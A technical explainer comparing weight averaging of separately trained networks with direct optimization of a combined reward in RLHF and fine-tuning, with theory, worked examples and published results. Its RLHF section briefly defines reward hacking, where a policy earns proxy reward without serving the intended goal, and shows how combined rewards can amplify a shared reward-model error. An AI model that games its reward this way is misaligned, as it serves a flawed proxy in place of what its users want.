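# Why directly optimizing a combined objective can do worse than averaging, and what that means for reward optimization

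## What is being compared when averaging is set against direct optimization?

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers step by step to lower a loss or raise a reward. Developers rarely care about only one measure. For example, a summary of a news article should be both complete and faithful to the article, and a chatbot should help its users but decline some requests. Developers usually multiply each measure by a coefficient, add the results, and train one network on the total. This total is the combined objective, and training on it is direct optimization.

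With weight averaging, developers instead train several networks separately, for instance one per objective, and then take the mean of their parameters, position by position. The averaged network often performs nearly as well as one trained by direct optimization, and *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) reported a few cases where it did better. It is surprising that averaging works at all, because the parameters interact strongly and no training run produced this combination of them.

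Averaging should not beat a perfect optimizer on the combined objective. This objective is J(θ) = Σᵢ λᵢRᵢ(θ), where θ is the network's weights, Rᵢ is the i-th reward and λᵢ is its coefficient. If the optimizer finds θ_opt, the weights with the highest J, then J(θ_opt) ≥ J(θ_avg), because the averaged weights θ_avg are just another setting of the same network. If averaging scores higher, some part of this argument does not apply.

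Perhaps the optimizer never reached θ_opt. Training takes a limited number of steps based on noisy gradient estimates, so it isn't guaranteed to reach it. Rame and colleagues point out that training on a weighted sum of rewards can give poor results even when that sum is exactly what the user wants, because the gradients of the separate rewards conflict or differ in variance.

The evaluation may also measure something other than J. One possible difference is the inputs, since networks are trained on one set and then used on new ones. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) averaged the weights of image classifiers saved at different moments of a single training run. The average often had a slightly worse training loss than the conventionally trained network but a clearly lower error on new images. They linked the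 gain to flatness, meaning that the loss changes little when the weights shift slightly (the opposite is sharpness). The reward may also differ between training and evaluation. Training uses a proxy reward, which only approximates what people want (the true reward). Experiments use a stronger or independent evaluator in place of the true reward.

Some of averaging's wins over direct optimization are only apparent. Averaging N specialists requires N training runs, while training one model on the combined objective requires one, so comparing the two resulting models gives averaging more compute. Direct optimization uses more compute when users want many different trade-offs, because each new set of coefficients needs its own training run. Tuning can also bias the comparison. *Model soups* (2022) introduced a "greedy soup", which adds a network to the average only if doing so improves the score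 on held-out data. The soup therefore cannot do worse than the best single network on that data, so showing a real gain requires fresh test data.

Scoring both models on the training reward and training inputs would separate the two genuine explanations. If the averaged model scores higher, direct optimization fell short of the best achievable training reward. If it scores lower there but higher on new inputs or a different reward, the gain comes from generalization or from the gap between proxy and true reward. Rame and colleagues scored their models on test inputs, so the averaged model's wins fit either explanation. They suggest that averaging helps by reducing variance, but they present this as speculation.

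They measure both approaches against the Pareto front, the set of solutions that cannot improve on one objective without losing on another. Because nobody knows the true front of a large network, they define it relative to a training procedure and hold architecture, data and algorithm constant across the two approaches. "Better than direct optimization" therefore means better than direct optimization with that particular algorithm.

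### The combined objective in RLHF

Much of the interest in averaging comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well under a reward learned from human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard pipeline. It starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model, a second network, learns from these comparisons to give any response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, ties scores to choices:

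P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

This formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes neither the fit nor the later training. In a combined objective, scaling up one reward model's scores has the same effect as raising that reward's coefficient.

In the last step the language model itself trains against the reward model. In this role it goes by the name of policy, written π(y|x): a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. With several rewards, the combined objective is

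J(π) = E[ Σᵢ λᵢRᵢ(x, y) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation E runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The last term is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this step. The number τ sets how heavy the cost is.

The penalty is there because the reward model is a rough proxy. Human labelers often disagree, and *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) cites an agreement rate of 72.6% for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI. A strongly optimized policy tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. Reward hacking means earning proxy reward without serving the intended goal. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

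### Four things called averaging

The literature uses "averaging" for at least four operations, and they differ in what the policy ends up training on.

| What developers average | When | What the policy trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for different goals | Before policy training | Σᵢ λᵢRᵢ(x, y) |
| Outputs of several reward models for one goal | Every time they score a response | The mean of the M scores |
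| Weights of several reward models for one goal | Once, before policy training | The score from one merged reward model |
| Weights of several policies | Once, after policy training | Each policy on its own reward |

Averaging rewards is itself a combined objective. A researcher who reports that "averaging the rewards" works well is reporting a success of direct optimization.

Averaging the outputs of reward models is a case of prediction ensembling, which runs several networks and averages their outputs. Like the combined objective, the average is a weighted sum of rewards, here with equal coefficients. But each Rᵢ in the combined objective measures a different goal, and the coefficients express a trade-off, while all M scores in an ensemble estimate the same thing, and averaging them is meant to cancel their individual errors. Ensembling requires running all M networks for every response.

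Ramé and colleagues average the weights of the reward models, so they only have to run one network instead of several. They then train the policy directly on the merged model's score. If this policy turns out better than one trained on an ordinary reward model, the improvement comes from a better proxy and is not evidence against direct optimization.

Only the averaging of policy weights replaces direct optimization. *Rewarded soups* trains a separate policy on each reward, then averages their weights as θ_avg = Σᵢ αᵢθᵢ. The user picks the mixing coefficients αᵢ after the policies are trained, without further training. *Model soups* instead averages networks trained on the same objective with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), so it involves no trade-off between objectives.

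### Linear mode connectivity

Averaging weights can only work if the networks on the straight line between two trained networks are themselves any good. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured this with the error barrier: the highest error anywhere on the line, minus the mean error of the two endpoints. They counted two networks as linearly connected if the barrier stayed below 2 percentage points. Rame and colleagues carry the idea over to rewards and require, for every reward Rₖ,

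Rₖ(Σᵢ αᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢRₖ(θᵢ).

Linear mode connectivity means that networks on the line between two endpoints perform at least as well as the interpolated performance of those endpoints. If two specialists each score 1 on their own reward and 0 on the other's, connectivity guarantees that their midpoint scores at least 0.5 on both. A network trained on the sum of the rewards could still score 0.7 on both. Connectivity therefore explains why averaging does not ruin the network, but not why averaging would ever do better than training on the sum.

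Networks trained from scratch usually lack the property. One reason is that the hidden units in a layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them, together with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. Suppose unit 1 detects edges and unit 2 detects colour in one network, while the other network has them the other way round. Averaging the two networks then produces two units that each mix edge and colour detection. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also allow other changes that preserve the function, including rotations of their internal coordinates.

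Sharing the random starting weights is not enough to prevent this. Frankle and colleagues took several randomly initialized image classifiers and trained two copies of each on the same data in different random orders. For all but the smallest network, error halfway between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. When they trained a single network for a while and then split it into two copies, the rise in error disappeared. A shared phase of 3% of training was enough for a small network (ResNet-20), and 20% was enough for a larger one trained on the ImageNet dataset (ResNet-50).

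Pre-training, the long first phase on a large general dataset, already provides such a shared phase. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found no barrier between image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, and clear barriers between classifiers trained from scratch. On three image datasets, the fine-tuned pairs were also much closer in weight space, at distances of about 180 to 220, against 780 to 820 for pairs trained from scratch. On chest X-rays the difference was small (200 against 255). For language models, *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) retrained RoBERTa and fine-tuned copies of it from successive checkpoints. After roughly 6,250 steps of pre-training, interpolation no longer reduced performance.

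The requirement that averaged models share a common start is practical rather than fundamental. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) interpolated between two independently pre-trained Pythia language models with a billion parameters each. Plain interpolation produced a loss barrier of 4.60, which fell to 0.23 after they aligned the two models' symmetries. The same method left a markedly higher barrier for another model, OLMo-7B, so alignment is not yet a dependable substitute for a common start.

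A common starting point does not always suffice either. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) compared text classifiers that were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in random seed. Some pairs had large barriers between them, and the models fell into clusters that matched different ways of solving the task. On one benchmark, one cluster relied on word overlap and the other on sentence structure. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) similarly reports that fine-tuning with a large learning rate can break the connection to the original model, and that the two models then rely on different cues.

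The effect of training length is harder to judge. Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training steps on two tasks and saw no harm. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) trained specialists for mathematics, code and other domains for up to five times as long as was best for each on its own. A plain average of these specialists lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy. The barrier between pairs of specialists also grew, but stayed moderate. Averages can therefore deteriorate badly well before the specialists reach separate regions of weight space.

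### Why a weight average resembles an ensemble

When the networks do stay close, a short calculation shows what their average computes. Let f(x, θ) be the output of the network with weights θ, and write Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ_avg for the distance of network i from the average. A first-order Taylor expansion around the average gives

f(x, θᵢ) = f(x, θ_avg) + ∇f(x, θ_avg) · Δᵢ + O(‖Δᵢ‖²).

Now take the weighted mean over all networks. By the definition of an average, Σᵢ αᵢΔᵢ = 0, so the middle term cancels:

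Σᵢ αᵢ f(x, θᵢ) = f(x, θ_avg) + O(Δ²), where Δ is the largest of the distances.

The left side is the prediction ensemble. The individual networks' outputs differ from one another at first order in the distance between their weights, while the ensemble and the weight average differ only at second order. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) proves this for equal mixing coefficients, and Rame and colleagues adapt the proof to arbitrary ones. For example, let f(θ) = θ², with two networks at θ = 0.9 and θ = 1.1. Their outputs are 0.81 and 1.21, the ensemble gives 1.01, and the weight average gives 1.00. If the networks are instead at 0 and 2, the ensemble gives 2 and the weight average still gives 1.

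Averaging the networks' weights poorly approximates ensembling them when the networks have drifted far apart, or when the gradient ∇f changes quickly between them. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) states the condition in terms of training time, saying that the averaged network and the ensemble agree once the model's gradients have stopped changing. In an image-captioning test by Rame and colleagues, the ensemble scored better than the averaged network but took twice as much compute to run.

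For RLHF the expansion has a further consequence. The combined objective with its KL penalty has a known optimum, which Liu and colleagues give for a general reward. With the weighted sum in place of that reward it reads

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(Σᵢ λᵢRᵢ(x, y)/τ).

Suppose each specialist reaches the optimum πᵢ for its own reward, with the same τ and reference policy, and the λᵢ sum to one. Then Σᵢ λᵢ log πᵢ equals log π_opt up to a constant for each prompt, so averaging the specialists' log-probabilities yields exactly the policy that direct optimization is meant to find. By the Taylor argument, averaging their weights yields nearly the same policy as long as they stay close. The two methods should therefore perform about equally well. But real training runs stop short of their optimum, and second-order terms add up over long responses, so either method may do better in practice.

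Averaging, like an ensemble, can cancel mistakes that the models make independently, but not errors they all make on the same responses. Neyshabur and colleagues found that classifiers fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights make more similar mistakes than classifiers trained from scratch. Averaging depends on the models sharing a starting point, so their errors overlap and averaging can correct fewer of them.

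## How often does averaging beat training on the combined objective?

Plain weight averaging usually matches or does worse than training directly on the combined objective when both are tuned comparably. Most published wins come from more elaborate merges, for which researchers searched for good coefficients but often kept the direct run's settings fixed. The case for averaging is strongest in reinforcement learning. At the company T-Tech, joint training on three rewards damaged skills that a merge of three specialist models kept, although a longer joint run from a better starting point nearly closed the gap.

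Many of these tests combine objectives by mixing data rather than by adding rewards. If a share qᵢ of the training examples comes from dataset i, and Lᵢ is the average loss on that dataset, then the run minimizes Σᵢ qᵢLᵢ. Training on mixed data therefore also directly optimizes a combined objective, with the shares as its coefficients.

### Summed rewards against averaged policies

In 2023, Rame and colleagues compared the two approaches on Meta's LLaMA-7B language model, after tuning it to follow instructions. They trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), then the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. To save compute, they updated only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the model. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and another scored factual accuracy. They trained one policy on each reward and averaged the two policies, varying the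 coefficient from 0 to 1. For the direct approach, they ran PPO on (1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂, with a new run for each value of μ.

Each approach produces a curve of trade-offs between the two rewards. Rame and colleagues compared the curves by hypervolume, which here means the area between a curve and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, the area was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for the summed reward, so averaging did about 8% worse. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for averaging and 1.186 for the sum, so averaging did about 1% better. Ordinary variation between PPO runs could explain gaps of this size.

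Results on their other tasks were similarly mixed. In image captioning, both approaches had an area of 0.140. In a simulated walking task, a run on the equally weighted sum slightly beat the averaged policies. For locating objects of different sizes in a picture, neither the summed reward nor a uniform average improved much on the starting model. Averaging won most clearly in image generation, which did not use PPO. Instead, the researchers generated one set of 10,000 images and, for each reward, discarded the lower-scoring half and fine-tuned a copy of the model on the rest.

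Every run used the same default settings, and only the reward changed. Averaging took two runs in total, and Rame and colleagues found that direct optimization needed far more to reach the same expected reward across all possible user preferences.

Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) repeated the comparison with PPO and three equally weighted rewards in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*. For small molecules, the average score was 1.291 with the combined reward and 1.306 with averaged specialists. For DNA sequences, the scores were 0.5667 and 0.5666. Both results cover only the Pareto-optimal outputs among each model's samples, so they describe each model's best outputs, not its typical ones.

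Averaging did better on summaries of Reddit posts, scoring 0.473 against 0.453 for the combined-reward policy. But on this task the researchers tried seven sets of merge coefficients and kept the one that the reward models rated highest, and the same reward models supplied three of the four components of the final score. The combined-reward policy had no such selection step. It also received a third as much training, because averaging used three policies, each trained for the same number of steps as the combined-reward policy.

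Ghari and colleagues also show that the two approaches are the ends of one scale. Suppose all specialists start from the same weights ρ, and each takes one gradient step of size η on its own loss Lᵢ. Their weighted average is then

Σᵢ wᵢ(ρ − η∇Lᵢ(ρ)) = ρ − η∇(Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ)(ρ), with Σᵢ wᵢ = 1.

The right side is one gradient step on the combined objective. Merging after every step is therefore the same as direct optimization, at least for plain gradient descent, and merging once at the end is ordinary weight averaging. The methods differ in how long the specialists train alone before they merge.

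Merging at an intermediate interval gave the highest average score on each of the three tasks. The best scores were 1.402 on molecules, merging every 4 steps out of 100; 0.593 on DNA, every 8 out of 200; and 0.485 on summaries, every 40 out of 160. For convex losses, Ghari and colleagues prove a bound on the distance from the best achievable combined loss, and one term grows with the square of the merging interval. They caution that a tighter bound mostly reflects better convergence in training and may come with more overfitting.

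### Three rewards at T-Tech

The most detailed test with recent methods comes from an industrial project. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, adapted the open model Qwen3-32B for more than 200 internal applications at T-Tech, mostly in Russian. They wanted to improve three things:

- **General chat.** A reward model scores the response, with a penalty for excess length.
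- **Instruction following.** Programs check whether the response meets explicit constraints, and a reward model penalizes responses that pass these checks but are otherwise poor.
- **Function calling**, in which the model writes a request to an outside tool. The reward is 1 if the request exactly matches a reference and 0 otherwise.

The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each prompt belonged to one domain and used that domain's reward, so the proportion of prompts from each domain set the trade-off in the joint runs.

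The team first explored joint training on an 8-billion-parameter model, starting from a supervised checkpoint that covered all the domains. Training on instruction following and function calling together raised instruction following from 0.731 to 0.801 but lowered function calling in English from 61.2 to 54.5. When they added the chat reward, function calling recovered to 62.3, but instruction following dropped to 0.687, below where it had started.

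Other joint settings did much better. Giving each batch prompts from only one domain brought instruction following back to 0.737, with function calling at 62.1. Starting from a model already trained on the chat reward helped more. Training that model on a mix of 65% function-calling and 35% instruction-following prompts raised instruction following from 0.727 to 0.800, English function calling from 60.8 to 63.8, and the chat scores. The damage depended heavily on the starting point and the schedule. The 8B experiments show that joint training can fail, but they didn't include a merged model, so they don't show whether averaging would have done better.

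The team compared joint training with merging on 32-billion-parameter models. It trained three specialists from one shared supervised checkpoint and ran the strongest joint configuration from each of the two starting points.

| 32B model | Public chat benchmark | In-house chat benchmark | Instruction following | Function calling, English | Function calling, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared supervised checkpoint | 92.45 | 66.00 | 0.787 | 68.59 | 58.18 |
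| Specialist for that column | 95.26 | 70.73 | 0.827 | 72.25 | 66.73 |
| Merge of the three specialists | 93.87 | 69.57 | 0.799 | 72.27 | 65.96 |
| Joint training from the shared checkpoint | 94.04 | 70.27 | 0.770 | 70.38 | 60.88 |
| Joint training from the chat specialist, 1.7 times the budget | 94.65 | 70.45 | 0.786 | 72.06 | 65.29 |

Starting from the shared checkpoint, joint training scored slightly higher than the merge on chat and clearly lower on everything else. Tsymboi and colleagues repeated the merge with five combinations of late checkpoints, which gives a rough idea of the noise: the standard deviation was 0.77 points on the in-house chat benchmark, 0.003 on instruction following and 0.36 points on Russian function calling. The joint run's lead on chat is smaller than one standard deviation, but its deficits of 0.029 on instruction following and 5.1 points on function calling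 are many times larger than the standard deviations for those benchmarks. These figures leave out the variation between independent training runs, which is probably larger.

Joint training that started from the chat specialist came much closer to merging. It led on both chat benchmarks, trailed by less than a point on function calling and was 0.013 behind on instruction following. Tsymboi and colleagues describe this as parity. They still prefer merging because of what each method requires when they add a skill. Joint training needs a new search for the right balance, while merging needs one more specialist and a search that involves only evaluation.

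Merging also lost some of the specialists' gains. The instruction-following specialist gained 0.040 over the shared checkpoint, but the merged model kept only 0.012 of that. It kept about nine tenths of the gain in Russian function calling.

It is unclear whether joint training from the shared checkpoint had as much compute as the three specialists together. Training the specialists took about 130 hours in total on 32 H100 processors, but Tsymboi and colleagues give the joint runs' budgets only relative to other runs. They tuned both methods, trying eight joint configurations at 8B and running a grid search over the merge coefficients on validation data.

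The choice of merging method mattered as much as the choice between merging and joint training. The team used spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc between two weight vectors θ₁ and θ₂ instead of a straight line:

θ(t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω)/sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(tΩ)/sin Ω] θ₂,

where Ω is the angle between the vectors and t runs from 0 to 1. Copies fine-tuned from the same model usually have a small angle between them, and the formula is then almost a plain weighted average. With Ω = 0.1 radians and t = 0.5, for example, both coefficients are 0.5006 instead of 0.5. The larger departure from plain averaging is that T-Tech used different coefficients for different parts of the network.

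They first merged the instruction-following and function-calling specialists, then added the chat specialist. This order scored 69 on the in-house chat evaluation, while the other two scored 65 to 66 with the same coefficients. Merging all three at once scored 64.4 even with the best coefficients, below the shared supervised checkpoint and almost six points below joint training. A team that had used only that method would have concluded that joint training was better for chat.

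T-Tech found that mixing domains caused a problem in reinforcement learning but no comparable problem in the supervised training before it. One supervised run on all domains scored 0.787 on instruction following, compared with 0.798 for a run on that domain alone. The all-domain run was less than a point behind on function calling and ahead on both chat benchmarks.

### Mixed data against merged models

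Other groups did find gains from merging, both in supervised training and in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) tried to make Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, both safe and generally useful in six languages. They trained one model on general data and another on safety data, then merged the two. The direct approach was to train a single model on a mixture with 15% safety data. GPT-4 judged the responses. The DPO results below are all relative to the original model.

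| Model | Change in harmful responses | Win rate on general prompts |
|---|---|---|
| General data only | −39.2% | 70.7% |
| Mixture with 15% safety data | −54.7% | 71.0% |
| Safety data only | −68.2% | 75.0% |
| Linear merge | −48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP merge | −57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES merge | −65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES merge | −55.9% | 78.5% |

TIES keeps only the largest weight changes and resolves conflicts between their signs, and DARE-TIES first drops some of the changes at random. Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging outperforms mixing and that SLERP is the best compromise. SLERP also beat the mixture on both measures after supervised training. It reduced harmful responses by 58.2%, compared with 56.6% for the mixture, and won 72.6% of general comparisons, compared with 67.4%.

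The mixture was a weak baseline, however. The model trained only on safety data beat it on both measures, which suggests that 15% safety data was too little. The researchers tried five values for each merge coefficient but compared the merged models against only the 15% mixture. A similar search over mixtures might have removed some or all of merging's advantage.

The linear merge, a plain average, matched the safety-only model's win rate but reduced harmful responses much less. SLERP's better result probably has little to do with interpolating along an arc instead of a straight line. Aakanksha and colleagues let the coefficients vary gradually through the network for every method except the linear merge, so SLERP had many more possible settings.

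Direct optimization did better in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* by Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), who trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with DPO to be helpful, honest and harmless. They compared three ways of choosing the data for direct optimization. The best, Hummer, filters out preference pairs that conflict with each other. For merging, they trained five specialists on different groups of the same datasets and compared thirteen methods of combining them. Their overall score is the average percentage gain over the starting model across the three goals.

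On Llama-3, the best mixture gained 10.2%, a version of Rewarded Soups gained 9.6%, and a plain weight average gained 7.4%. The simplest mixture gained only 3.9%, so a comparison with that mixture alone would have favoured averaging. On Mistral, the best mixture gained 1.5%, while both averages stayed within 0.2% of the starting model.

Four of the thirteen merging methods beat the best mixture on each model, but only two did so on both. These two use singular value decomposition to split each specialist's weight changes into ranked directions, keep the strongest directions, and make those from different specialists orthogonal before adding them. The better of the two, which Yang and colleagues developed themselves, gained 15.0% on Llama-3 and 3.4% on Mistral.

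Most of the 15.0% comes from one benchmark, which tests how the model handles refusals. The score on it rose from 27 to 69, while average helpfulness improved by only 1.4%. The best mixture was ahead on helpfulness, and the merge was ahead on honesty and harmlessness. The comparison also included thirteen merging methods but only three mixtures, so the best merge was more likely than the best mixture to score high by chance.

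### Specialists that do not average well

T-Tech gave its specialists a shared phase of supervised training on every domain before training them separately. Without such a phase, averaging can fail badly. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pre-trained Qwen3-4B model separately on mathematics and on code, then averaged the two specialists in different proportions. As the code specialist's share rose, accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 fell from about 85% to below 50%, and no average came close to matching both specialists in their own domains.

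Part of this decline comes from the models being averaged. The code specialist scored only about 54% on MATH-500, so any path towards it had to lose accuracy. As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose training each branch on 70% of its own domain and 30% of the other. Averages of branches trained this way stayed strong on both tasks over a wide range of weightings.

They found a different failure when they merged a model that answers briefly with one that reasons at length. The merged model gave uniformly short or uniformly long answers, depending on which specialist had the larger share of the merge, instead of switching between the two styles on request as intended. When the branches were trained on a mixture of both styles, the merged model kept the styles separate.

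The full method, Mixture-Trained Merging, repeats this in rounds. Each round trains several branches, evaluates many possible merges, uses the best one as the next starting point and adjusts the data for each branch. On both models tested, it had a higher average score than all the alternatives, including a single training run whose data proportions came from the best merge coefficients.

Plain merging of the pure specialists also did better than that single run on some benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B, a linear merge scored 83.1% on MATH-500 and the single run scored 80.4%. With OLMo-7B, the merge scored 64.6% on a coding benchmark and the single run scored 62.2%. The single run used data proportions that had worked well for merging, which may not be the best for direct training.

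Kim and colleagues searched for merging coefficients using the same benchmarks they report, which favours merging. Merging also used more compute, because each specialist and each mixture run trained on 10,000 examples, so a merge of three specialists drew on three times as many examples as a mixture run. Their cost table gives the same value for one specialist and for a merge of several, so they apparently counted parallel branches as one.

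A smaller test avoids some of these problems. Kim and colleagues applied the data mixtures and coefficients they had found with Qwen3-4B to Qwen2.5-0.5B without a new search. Mixture-Trained Merging, which uses both averaging and direct training, scored 37.5 on average across mathematics, code and instruction following. A uniform merge of pure specialists scored 34.1 and a single run on a uniform mixture scored 33.4, so simple averaging and simple direct training did about equally well overall. The uniform merge led the single run by about four points on mathematics and code but trailed by six on instruction following.

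In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) report the worst result for averaging. They extended a 7-billion-parameter model to mathematics, code, tool use and safety. One model retrained on all the new data scored 47.8 overall, while a model made by averaging the weights of four specialists scored 36.9. The averaged model scored lower in every new domain, with gaps of 16 points on mathematics and 26 on tool use, where it also scored below the original model.

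The gap widened when training included extra pre-training on large domain collections. Retraining on everything then reached 50.5, while the averaged model scored 6.5, far below the original model's 31.3. Models trained this long on different data have probably moved too far apart to average. Kozodoi and colleagues saw a similar but milder decline when they trained specialists for too long.

The cases where averaging did worse are consistent with T-Tech's success. T-Tech's specialists started from a model that could already do all three tasks and trained for only 100 to 200 steps, at a learning rate of one millionth and with a KL penalty. Kim and colleagues started from a model without any fine-tuning and used a learning rate twenty times higher. Averaging seems to work when each specialist makes a small change to a model that already has the other skills, but no experiment has varied these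 conditions one at a time.

### What recent models use instead of joint reinforcement learning

Tsymboi and colleagues describe weight averaging as a standard step in large training systems, citing Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's models, including Aya Expanse. The term covers different practices, though. Llama 3's developers averaged models from runs with different data versions or hyperparameters, which is closer to a model soup than to merging one specialist per reward. T-Tech's own model does merge specialists, and it handles 116 million requests a month.

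Another option is to train on the objectives one after the other. Kim and colleagues count Qwen3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade among the models trained this way, and they warn that the result depends on the order and length of the stages. In tests by Morrison and colleagues, training on the new domains in sequence scored 45.3, worse than retraining on all of them together but much better than averaging.

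Developers can also keep the specialists separate inside one larger network. Morrison and colleagues gave each specialist its own feed-forward layers, averaged the remaining weights, and trained a small router to send each word or word fragment to particular specialists. This model scored 49.1, compared with 47.8 for retraining without the extra pre-training stage. It is also several times larger than the retrained model, so the comparison does not control for size.

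Distillation from several teachers avoids the larger network. Developers train one specialist per domain with reinforcement learning and then train a single student to imitate them. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in 2025, the specialists wrote training examples for the final model. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, the student writes its own responses, and the teacher for the relevant domain provides feedback on every token, the word or word fragment that a model produces at each step. In a simple form of the second method, the student minimizes

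Σᵢ qᵢ E[KL(π ‖ πᵢ)],

where πᵢ is the teacher for domain i, qᵢ is that domain's share of the prompts, and the expectation runs over those prompts.

This method also optimizes a combined objective in one training run, but each term measures the model's distance from a teacher instead of a raw reward. The teachers do not need to be linearly connected, because the method does not average their weights. It does require an additional training run, whereas merging requires only a search over coefficients.

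Distillation does not always replace joint reinforcement learning. After distillation, DeepSeek ran a single GRPO stage that combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences, and reported that this balanced the domains well and avoided the forgetting that comes with training on them one after another.

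## Why can training on the sum of rewards fall short of its own optimum?

In theory, training on the sum of rewards and averaging specialists lead to the same policy when both work perfectly. In practice, direct training often falls short because one reward is easier to earn or has a larger scale. The policy learns that reward early and then rarely produces the responses it would need to learn the harder skill. Better scaling, coefficients or schedules often recover much of the lost performance.

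### The optimum that both approaches aim for

For a single prompt, let R(y) = Σᵢ λᵢRᵢ(y) be the weighted reward of response y. The combined objective with its KL penalty is then

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [R(y) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Its optimum, as given earlier, is π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/τ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this formula for R(y) and substituting the result into J gives

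J(π) = τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The KL term is zero when π = π_opt and positive otherwise, so every other policy falls short of the optimum by τ times its KL divergence from π_opt.

Averaging the log-probabilities of perfectly trained specialists πᵢ also gives π_opt, so π_opt is proportional to the product Πᵢ πᵢ^λᵢ. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this product to combine specialists without further training.

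For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives each the same probability, and τ = 1. The first reward scores them 2, 0 and 1.5, and the second scores them 0, 2 and 1.5. The two rewards have equal coefficients.

| Policy | A | B | C | Combined objective J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.167 |
| Specialist for the first reward | 0.574 | 0.078 | 0.348 | 0.960 |
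| Specialist for the second reward | 0.078 | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.960 |
| Average of the specialists' probabilities | 0.326 | 0.326 | 0.348 | 1.174 |
| Average of their log-probabilities (the combined optimum) | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.452 | 1.196 |

C is the most likely response under the combined optimum, though not under either specialist, because it scores well on both rewards. Response A scores well on only one. Its probability falls from 0.574 under the specialist for that reward to 0.274 under the combined optimum, which is lower than under the reference policy. Averaging the specialists' probabilities directly, which is the same as picking a specialist at random for each prompt, gives C a probability of 0.348.

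The combined optimum favours C even if C's high scores are a mistake. Suppose C is worthless to people and both reward models overrate it, while their scores for A and B are accurate. The expected true reward is then 0.667 for the reference policy, 0.652 for each specialist and 0.548 for the combined optimum, so combining the rewards makes this shared error worse. If the first reward model overrates C but the second correctly scores it 0, the combined optimum gives C a probability of 0.280, less than the first specialist does. Direct training has the same optimum, so in the ideal case both kinds of error affect it exactly as they affect averaging.

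This equivalence requires the KL penalty. With τ = 0.1, each specialist gives C a probability of only 0.7%, while the combined optimum gives it 98.7%. The product of the specialists recovers the optimum only if they learn those small probabilities accurately, and a specialist that rarely samples C gets little feedback on it. Without the penalty, the specialists would choose only A or only B, and their probabilities would contain no information about C. Shi and colleagues prove that without the penalty, no method that combines only the policies can guarantee a good result.

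They also bound the loss from imperfect specialists. If every log-probability is within L of its ideal value, and the KL divergence from the reference policy to each specialist, real or ideal, is at most C, the combined policy falls short by at most 2e^C · L. The log-probability condition must hold for every possible response, which is demanding for long texts because small errors on each token add up.

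Language models also generate text one token at a time, while the product form applies to whole responses. Suppose both specialists are equally likely to start with either of two words, but agree on how to continue after one word and disagree after the other. The exact product gives a higher probability to the word after which they agree. Averaging log-probabilities token by token gives the two words equal probability, because it ignores later tokens. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding token by token may reduce performance.

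Averaging weights adds a further approximation. If the specialists differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their weights averages their logits (log-probabilities before normalization), which is equivalent to averaging log-probabilities token by token. This equivalence is not guaranteed in general. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which no interpolation between the specialists' weights gives the combined optimum. Even when some interpolation does, its mixing coefficients may differ from the reward coefficients.

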